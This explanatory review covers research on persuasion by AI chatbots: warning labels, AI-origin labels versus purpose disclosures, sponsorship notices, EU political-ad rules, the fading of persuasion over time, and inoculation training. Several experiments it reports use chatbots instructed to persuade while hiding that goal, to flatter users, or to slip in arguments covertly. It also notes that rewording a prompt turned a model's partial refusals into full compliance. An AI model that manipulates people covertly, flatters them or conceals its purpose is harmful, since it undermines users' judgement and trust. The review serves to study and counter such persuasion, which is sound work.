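Warnings reduced persuasion only when people had a reason and a chance to think about the message. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants, for example by telling students that a new exam would start soon or only in several years. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and had practically no effect when it didn't. They also had no significant effect in three studies where an unrelated task distracted people between the warning and the message. A banner above a chat may likewise have little effect on a distracted reader.

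Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, and warnings that gave only the topic and position reduced it by 0.42. Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, doesn't explain these results well, because the warnings had about the same effect when they didn't mention intent. Wood and Quinn think both kinds of warning prompt people to rehearse their own views and look for flaws in the other side's.

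Wood and Quinn also found that when researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the message, warned people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the message's position. This shift almost disappeared if the researchers then said that the message was cancelled. Wood and Quinn suggest that people agreed early so that they wouldn't feel gullible later. Answers on an attitude scale can therefore reflect how people want to see themselves as well as what they think about the issue.

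Reactance does occur when the message is pushy. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a 2025 set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that language threatening people's freedom modestly increased reactance, with a correlation of 0.20. It also linked anger to weaker persuasion, and a chatbot that politely offers statistics gives people less reason to be angry.

Sponsorship notices are closer to what a regulator might require of a chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on notices such as "#spon" on a social media post or a product-placement logo on television. The notices made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising and to understand that it was meant to persuade them, with a correlation of about 0.26 for each. They slightly lowered credibility (−0.13) and opinions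 of the brand (−0.11), but had no significant effect on whether people intended to buy.

Eisend and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which people who understood that a message was meant to persuade them thought less of the brand. Those who only recognised it as advertising remembered the brand better but did not think less of it. The model relies on correlations between survey answers, so it is weak evidence about causes. If it is right, though, an AI-origin label should affect readers' opinions even less than the word "advertisement" does, because AI also writes plenty of text that isn't trying to persuade anyone.

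*Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that awareness of disclosures was rather low, although people who noticed one recognised the persuasion. In *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020), adding a message designed to activate persuasion knowledge strengthened the effect of a sponsorship notice on distrust.

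### One chatbot with three different notices

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose issues on which the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had been especially persuasive, and gave their chatbot the same instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide the goal. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

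In trial runs, the model refused five times out of ten to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When the researchers changed the wording to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", it argued for the policy ten times out of ten.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- The first group saw no notice.
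- The second saw an AI-origin label. A card with the EU icon stayed on screen for at least ten seconds and stated that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The third saw the same label plus a purpose disclosure. It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and described its method of presenting facts and expert opinions. It also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion and not to admit this.

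The software that ran the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments.

| Notice | Average attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI-origin label | 13.1 |
| AI-origin label and purpose disclosure | 6.3 |

After adjusting for starting opinions, the purpose disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. Only 79% of the third group correctly recalled the disclosure afterwards. The researchers estimate that it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among the people who took it in.

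The equivalence test gives stronger evidence than a comparison of averages that the AI-origin label had less effect than the purpose disclosure. The label would have passed the test even with a bound of 2.1 points instead of 3.7, so any effect it had was probably less than a third as large as the disclosure's. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

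The label was unlikely to make a difference because people already knew the information it gave. In the group without a label, 98% correctly answered that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30% reported remembering a label, though they had not seen one. The result does not show what effect a label has in a social media feed, where readers may not know who or what wrote a post. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, however, the label changed many readers' beliefs about the author but had no detectable effect on persuasion.

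### More objections but no more anger

People who saw the purpose disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. On seven-point scales, they scored 0.71 points higher on persuasion knowledge than people who saw only the label, rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative, and reported 0.49 points more counterarguing. In the transcripts, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label, which gives some support to the self-reports. Anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group.

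This looks more like persuasion knowledge than reactance. But participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion on the policy, so the experiment can't show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift. Some may have held on to their view first and then remembered objecting more than they had.

Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may also be reluctant to admit that it did. That reluctance would reflect the same concern for self-image that Wood and Quinn suspected behind early agreement, and it would make the disclosure look more protective than it was. The researchers asked for opinions only right after the conversation. Asking again a few weeks later, or offering a petition to sign, would help separate real resistance from this reluctance.

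The disclosure also damaged the campaign's reputation. People rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable, and their support for penalties against it was 0.35 points higher. The AI-origin label alone had no such effect. The damage was limited, since even with the disclosure people rated the methods at roughly 4.5 out of 7, slightly on the acceptable side.

False claims do not explain the chatbot's influence. The researchers checked 12,681 of its claims with the same automated method as Hackenburg and colleagues and rated 95.7% accurate, compared with 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in the earlier study. The comparison is imperfect because the fact-checking software searched the web on different dates, but newer models may be able to supply many facts while inventing fewer. If so, a rule against false claims would do little about a persuasive chatbot of this kind, whereas disclosing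 its purpose halved the influence of arguments that were mostly true.

### Why warnings about flattery did less

Other explicit warnings have had much weaker effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. The third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

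The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral character by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. But people were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

These results don't rule out a small but meaningful effect of the warnings. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. For how right people felt, the 95% intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 with one explicit warning and 0.20 with the other. They exclude a reduction as large as the purpose disclosure's effect on persuasion, which was 0.25 standard deviations. Everyone talked to the flattering model, so the experiment can't show what share of the model's influence the warnings removed.

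The wording may account for some of the difference. Readers told that a chatbot "may" agree with people can suppose that it isn't doing so now, and people readily believe that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them. The purpose disclosure left no room for such doubts, because it named the position and quoted the instructions. The flattering chatbot's instructions to take the user's side were just as firm, so its banner understated what it was doing. The study also suggests that warnings can give people a false sense of understanding the system, which could make them rely on it more.

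The two chatbots also persuaded in different ways. A sceptical person can check a statistic or think of a counterexample, but flattery gives them little to refute. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that none of the banners reduced, and people can respond to a compliment even when they know it is insincere.

Flattery also supports what people already want to believe. The studies that Wood and Quinn combined used messages that contradicted people's views, and the warnings seem to have helped by prompting people to defend those views. To resist being told they were right in a quarrel, people would have to argue against themselves. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results don't support this explanation, since they found no evidence that their disclosure prompted less counterarguing among people who already supported the policy. A good test would be to give the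 flattering chatbot a banner stating that it has instructions to take the user's side. If people were still just as sure of themselves, wording would not be the problem.

### Should the law require purpose disclosures?

There is a fairly strong case for a law requiring organisations that set up a chatbot to persuade people to disclose that purpose. The organisation knows the chatbot's aim and controls the screen where the notice would appear, so it could comply easily. People object to covert influence mainly because its purpose is hidden, and disclosure addresses that directly. A regulator also wouldn't have to decide whether the chatbot's arguments are true, fair or good for the country.

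Readers can respond only to the purpose that the organisation discloses. A campaign could put "Ask me anything about your library" above a chatbot instructed to win votes for the tax. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could catch this example by comparing the notice with the chatbot's written instructions. A political preference that a developer had trained into the model would be much harder to catch, because there might be no instruction to compare.

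It is also unclear how much of the effect would carry over to a real notice. The experiment tested the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself. A law-abiding campaign would have no reason to give that instruction, so its notice would not mention one and might have less effect. Testing each part of the notice on a separate group would settle this.

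As with AI-origin labels, repetition may weaken the effect. Eisend and colleagues found that sponsorship notices harmed opinions of brands less in later studies, possibly because people had got used to them, but Wood and Quinn found that warnings produced stronger resistance to persuasion in more recent studies. Neither trend shows how people respond to seeing the same banner every day, which is a reason to start with politics and perhaps health rather than every shop's sales assistant.

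A more basic objection is that the notice weakens good persuasion along with bad. Suppose a health agency's chatbot would persuade 100 hesitant people to get vaccinated, but disclosing its purpose halved that number. Fifty people would go without a vaccine they might have wanted. The experiment can't show whether the disclosure improved anyone's judgement, because nearly all the chatbot's claims were accurate. To find out, researchers would have to give people both sound and misleading arguments and check whether the notice made them reject mainly the misleading ones.

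That objection applies more to an alarming notice than to openness. The chatbot kept about half of its influence after the disclosure, even with the sentence about concealment. An agency that hides its aim also risks losing more trust if people find out later, as Long and colleagues found when the CDC appeared to have concealed its use of AI. If a chatbot persuades some people only while they don't know its purpose, its influence on them is hard to call rational persuasion.

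The paid participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas a member of the public who reads that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion can close the window. A disclosure might therefore reduce a campaign's reach as well as its effect on those who stay. But people in a hurry might click past the notice without reading it.

### Political advertising rules as a model

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) already requires something similar for political adverts. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It covers adverts in any medium in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based (law firm Osborne Clarke, 2025).

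The duty to label falls on whoever publishes the advert, such as a newspaper, a radio station or an online platform. Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force* lists what has to accompany it:

- a statement that it is a political advertisement
- the sponsor's identity and, where applicable, that of whoever ultimately controls the sponsor
- the election, referendum or law it concerns, if any
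- a statement that the advert was targeted, if it was
- a transparency notice with further details

*Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, a summary by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that the notice includes the amount paid and that the sponsor is whoever requested the advert. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target adverts online. Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* reports that people must have supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use, and that advertisers may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions.

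If the Friends of the Library paid to print the library letter in a European newspaper, the newspaper would have to name the association and the vote. A resident who writes and delivers the same letter herself is probably expressing a personal opinion, not advertising.

The regulation does not govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider its logic a better model for them than labels about how content was made. A chatbot's notice would have to state which position the chatbot argues for as well as who the sponsor is, because people can easily mistake its answers for a balanced account. The experiment tested a notice that stated the position but not the sponsor, so it does not show how people would react to learning that a party, a trade union or a foreign government was paying for the conversation.

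### Text that leaves the chatbot

A purpose disclosure on a chatbot reaches only the person using it. The resident who asks for a letter in favour of the tax chose its purpose, so she would learn nothing new from a banner about it. If the model added a line about the letter's aim, she could delete it, and a watermark carries no information about purpose.

A platform can ask for a sponsor's name when somebody buys an advert. When somebody pastes generated text into an ordinary post, there may be no sale and no declared sponsor. Only the person posting the text reliably knows its purpose, so the platform has to guess it from the account's behaviour.

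This hardly matters for the library letter, because the neighbour can see that it is meant to win his vote. It matters far more for text whose aim is hidden, such as the articles that Iranian operatives published under the names of invented journalists. A purpose disclosure would have helped readers of those articles, but the operatives had good reason not to provide one, and the editors who published them did not know there was anything to disclose.

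## How well people resist persuasion, and whether resistance can be trained

When a model does not refuse to write a persuasive text, and the text carries no label stating its purpose, readers have only their own judgement to rely on. Research on election campaigns suggests that people are hard to persuade, while experiments with chatbots suggest the opposite. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Campaign studies measure effects during a real election, often on people who ignored the leaflet they were sent. Chatbot studies mostly measure opinions minutes after a conversation that researchers paid participants to have.

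### How little election campaigns persuade

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Their best guess for television and online adverts is also zero, based on less evidence.

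This can't be because the two sides' efforts cancel out. In each experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of people, who are then compared with similar people it didn't contact. The opposing campaign doesn't know who is in which group, so it can't target its response at only the people who were contacted.

Kalla and Broockman think campaign contact rarely changes votes in a general election because voters have little left to learn. Most choose by party label, and by election day they have heard the main arguments in the news. Contact many months earlier can shift opinions, but the shift fades before the vote. The same contact close to the vote usually has no effect, even at first.

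Campaigns have meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the voter. The library tax is a ballot measure, so the neighbour is easier to persuade about it than about the presidency. Campaigns can sometimes also find persuadable people in general elections. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn who responded. In one state, targeting voters based on these experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

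Survey experiments on adverts also find small effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign adverts moved opinions of candidates by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The effect in real elections is probably even smaller, because such experiments isolate one message from everything else voters hear, as Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*.

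### Vigilance, and why a conversation may get past it

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes results like these as evidence that people are not gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that humans evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them, since anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. People check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the reasons for it are good, and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. If a claim fails these checks, they mostly keep the view they had.

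Knowledge may protect people from persuasion because it gives them something to weigh new information against. In four experiments during the 2020 US presidential election, Broockman and Kalla showed 113,742 people a selection from 291 campaign messages. Voters changed their views more when a message told them something about a candidate they knew less about. They seem to weigh new information rather than blindly follow their party.

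People also noticed fairly subtle persuasion in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. People whose chatbot secretly argued about basic income were more likely than users of an unmodified chatbot to say that it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, though, and the two groups trusted their chatbots about equally and sent them a similar number of messages.

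The main reply to Mercier is that an advert repeats a claim voters may have heard many times, while a chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised with facts they have never come across, so checking those facts against what they already know does not help much. In the contest between AI models and human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

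Newer models have also done better in comparisons with adverts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advert, though the researchers took the advert figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it to match the new sample.

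Their results cast some doubt on facts as the explanation. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11 and had no overall benefit. The study covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the earlier finding still seems more likely to hold in general, though it may not hold for every model.

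Party loyalty also limits how well chatbots persuade people. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the models improved opinions of a candidate only among people who had initially opposed that candidate, and they were least effective in the polarised United States, as *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* points out. Vigilance seems to work best on familiar political choices and worst on policies people have hardly thought about.

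### How quickly the effect fades

Researchers who contacted people again after a conversation with an AI found that some of the persuasive effect remained but faded with time.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, one-sided talk about social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, average of three immigration questions | 5 weeks | 57% |
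| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, share supporting lower college fees | 5 weeks | about 38% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two figures from Chen, Kalla and colleagues come from the same people. The average answer kept more than half of its shift, but the share supporting the policy went from about 13 percentage points above the comparison group to about 5. Presumably some people moved from mild support back to neutral, a small move on the scale that takes them out of the share counted as supporters.

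The longest follow-up, in September 2026, reached 2,782 people. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and it covers only people who agreed to come back. The models' remaining effect still counts against the idea that people first answered only out of politeness, since few would keep that up for most of a year. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later.

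Human persuasion fades at least as fast as AI persuasion. In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students had almost the same effect as the chatbot, both immediately and after five weeks, so AI persuasion isn't unusually short-lived or durable. In an election, a message's timing matters more than whether AI produced it, because a message in the last few days has little time to wear off and opponents have little time to answer it.

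### From one conversation to a whole population

A persuasive conversation affects public opinion only if people have it. Suppose a conversation shifts attitudes by 10 points on a 100-point scale, 2% of the population has one, and 40% of the shift remains when it matters. The average attitude then moves by

$$10 \times 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.08 \text{ points.}$$

The 40% is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month. The 2% is invented and may be too high. Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

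The same researchers estimated the cost of persuading one voter. Adverts that offered participants no payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including computing costs. If 5 in every 100 participants stay persuaded, that is $74 per persuaded voter. Paying participants $1 reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. The equivalent figure for YouTube adverts was $100.

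Chatbots look cheaper than adverts in this comparison only because the researchers made unequal assumptions about the two, as they acknowledge. They assumed that 100% of the chatbot's effect would survive in the real world, but only 1% of an advert's effect in a survey experiment, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. A campaign can also show an advert to tens of millions of people, whereas the survey company had only about 110,000 active American users.

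Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use because companies that run popular chatbots don't have to pay for an audience. Even in the group where the chatbot had instructions to bring up basic income, it did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, it typically wrote 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

People whose earlier chats suggested many chances for the chatbot to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. The effect was larger among people with a chance for the subject to come up in the last 24 hours of the study (0.099 standard deviations) than among those with one in the last seven days (0.059), so the influence of passing remarks may fade within days.

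A chatbot that isn't told to take a side seems to be less of a concern. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models that simply discussed a topic had no measurable effect on which side people took, and the data ruled out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

### Close votes and vulnerable people

A small average effect can still decide a close vote. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum and 2% of them talk to a persuasive chatbot. If this adds 5 supporters for every 100 of them, as in the five-week follow-up, 1,000 votes move from no to yes, which changes the gap by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. Few national votes are that close, and an opponent's chatbot could cancel the gain.

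Local votes are different because a single person can reach a large share of the voters. If 4,000 people vote on the library tax, the resident's 400 letters could reach a tenth of them. Suppose a letter has 70% of the lasting effect of a conversation, or 3.5 extra supporters per 100 readers. The letters would win 14 votes and change the gap by 28. This assumes that people read a letter at home as carefully as paid participants do, so the true number is probably much lower. But a few votes can settle a local ballot.

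Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot talked one person in 10,000 out of taking a necessary medicine, no survey of public opinion would detect it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, 7% of people who heard the case for a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, so an ordinary average can include very large shifts. Even if an effect fades within months, the person may already have acted on it, for example by transferring their savings.

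### Who is easiest to persuade

The clearest pattern is that the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew relatively little (7.0 points). The lead was also larger among people who disagreed with the policy beforehand, partly because supporters had less room to increase their support. But no large group looks immune, since the models were significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined.

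Trust in AI probably also matters. Earlier studies found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had a larger effect on people who trusted their platform (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021), but the difference was not statistically significant. Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side of an issue than for the conservative side. Each side's arguments went only to people who disagreed with them, so the difference could come from the models or from the audience.

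These experiments don't show who is most at risk of harm, because the participants are mostly adults who sign up for online surveys and pass attention checks. Children, people in a mental health crisis and people with dementia are largely missing, and they may be the readers whose judgement it is least reasonable to rely on.

### How inoculation works

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds resistance to disease. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone had ever heard challenged, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal. People defended such beliefs badly because they had never needed to. The treatment has these steps:

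1. Warn people that someone may try to change their mind, so that they have a reason to prepare.
2. Show them a weakened version of the attack, such as a short argument that frequent brushing damages the gums.
3. Refute it, or have them refute it themselves.
4. Later, expose them to a full-strength attack and measure how far their belief moves.

Inoculation worked better than only giving people more reasons to brush their teeth. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains put its average benefit at about 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment. The meta-analysis also found that resistance extended to arguments the treatment had not mentioned, which *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) calls "umbrella protection".

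Preparing people for each false claim separately is impractical, so Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and their colleagues tried teaching people to recognise techniques that many false claims share. In their online game *Bad News*, players build a fake news site and learn to impersonate experts, stir up emotions and spread conspiracy theories. The researchers also made 90-second videos about tricks such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating, and showed them as adverts to about 5.4 million YouTube users. In a one-question test within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the technique than people who hadn't seen the video. The gain is small, but the adverts cost very little per viewer.

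The benefit of training fades without reminders. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found that the effect of the game *Bad News* lasted at least three months if they kept testing the players, but was no longer detectable after two months if they didn't. In experiments published in 2025, texts and videos could remain effective for about a month, while the game's effect faded sooner. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the effects last longer. People seem to lose the benefit mainly because they forget what they learned, so a single school lesson is unlikely to protect them for years.

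Most modern studies also test whether people can spot a technique, not whether they resist changing their minds. This is a serious gap for AI persuasion because the training videos teach people to notice scapegoating and emotional language, while chatbots persuade mainly by other means, often with a long series of plausible facts. Someone who had learned everything in the videos might find nothing suspicious in such a conversation.

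### Better judgement or more suspicion

Critics of inoculation argue that it makes people doubt true and false claims alike. Signal detection theory, originally a way of studying how people pick out faint signals, separates the two effects. It uses the share of false items that people call false ($H$) and the share of true items that they wrongly call false ($F$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

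The function $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that people are better at telling false items from true ones. A lower $c$ means that they are quicker to call anything false. These invented results show why both matter:

| | False items called false | True items called false | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
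| After training that only raises suspicion | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 |
| After training that improves judgement | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

If an experiment showed people only false items, both kinds of training would appear to produce the same 15-point improvement. In a feed of 1,000 posts of which 50 are false, people whose training only made them more suspicious would catch about 8 more false posts than before, but they would also reject 133 more true ones.

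Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used this method to reanalyse experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game. The games had mainly made players more likely to call news false, whether or not it was. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the greater danger from AI is a steady erosion of trust in institutions. If that is right, such training could add to that erosion.

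Supporters of inoculation have responded to critics by changing the training and by reanalysing the data. Leder and colleagues added an exercise in which players judged real examples and learned whether they were right, which improved their ability to tell true from false. Simchon and colleagues applied signal detection to 33 inoculation experiments and found that inoculation improved this ability on average without making people more suspicious in general. Van der Linden co-wrote that analysis, but it covers far more experiments than the critics did. Inoculation probably improves judgement a little, though some games may not, and any new programme should be tested on true items as well as false ones.

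### Preparing people for persuasion by AI

A short lesson about AI can have a large immediate effect on how well people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a model, some participants read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident but be wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other.

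Such warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because people moved little on some topics even without a warning. The percentage may understate the protection. The models usually argued against people's initial views, and people who first give a strong answer tend to give a milder one the second time even without persuasion. If this caused some of the shift, the warnings removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

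Adding to the warning which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. This is surprising because, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label that only identified the chatbot as AI did not change its persuasive effect, but a detailed disclosure of its purpose halved that effect. Perhaps people mainly need to hear that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. If so, teachers and public broadcasters could provide much of the benefit without cooperation from the organisation behind the chatbot. However, participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and someone who heard it at school a year earlier might not think of it.

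The warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that its effect was specific. But as with the purpose disclosure, the experiments can't show whether the warning made people reject mainly the misleading arguments, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on this.

Practice might build resistance better than reading a paragraph about persuasion. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience AI's failures for themselves, not just be told about them. For example, they could practise with a chatbot that argues for a false claim and then reveals which facts it invented or left out. Direct tests of this idea are hard to find. In the nearest study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), reflective conversations with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be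 wrong. The effect, about 0.41 standard deviations among 400 people, was just as large two weeks later. However, humility could make people easier to persuade as well as more careful. A proper test would compare how trained and untrained people respond to an unfamiliar chatbot some weeks after the training, with half of each group hearing sound arguments and half hearing misleading ones.

### When the reader's judgement is enough

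Resisting every persuasive message would be a poor aim, because some are right. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers the possibility that if facts persuade best, each side will find or invent facts to suit itself, but he doubts that facts will lose their value entirely. Readers who respond to evidence can still be corrected after false evidence misleads them.

The library letter is a fairly safe case. The neighbour can see what the writer wants from him, he knows something about the town, and he has time to ask someone who opposes the tax. The evidence on ballot measures suggests that the letter may change some votes, but that is a normal purpose of letters in a local debate. A letter that arrived the night before the vote and falsely reported a closure would be much less safe, because he could not easily check the claim and its effect would not have time to fade.

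A party's leaflet in a general election is relatively safe, since most readers have already made up their minds. A long private conversation about an unfamiliar policy is riskier, because the user knows little about it and nobody else sees the claims. Such conversations will have little effect on national opinion unless many people have them, but there is a case for protecting the user even if elections aren't in danger.

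Findings about the average voter barely apply to a frightened patient or a lonely pensioner. One conversation may be enough to harm them, and a warning helps only if they are calm enough to use it. Training can help people who get regular reminders, but developers can't count on it because most users have never had any.
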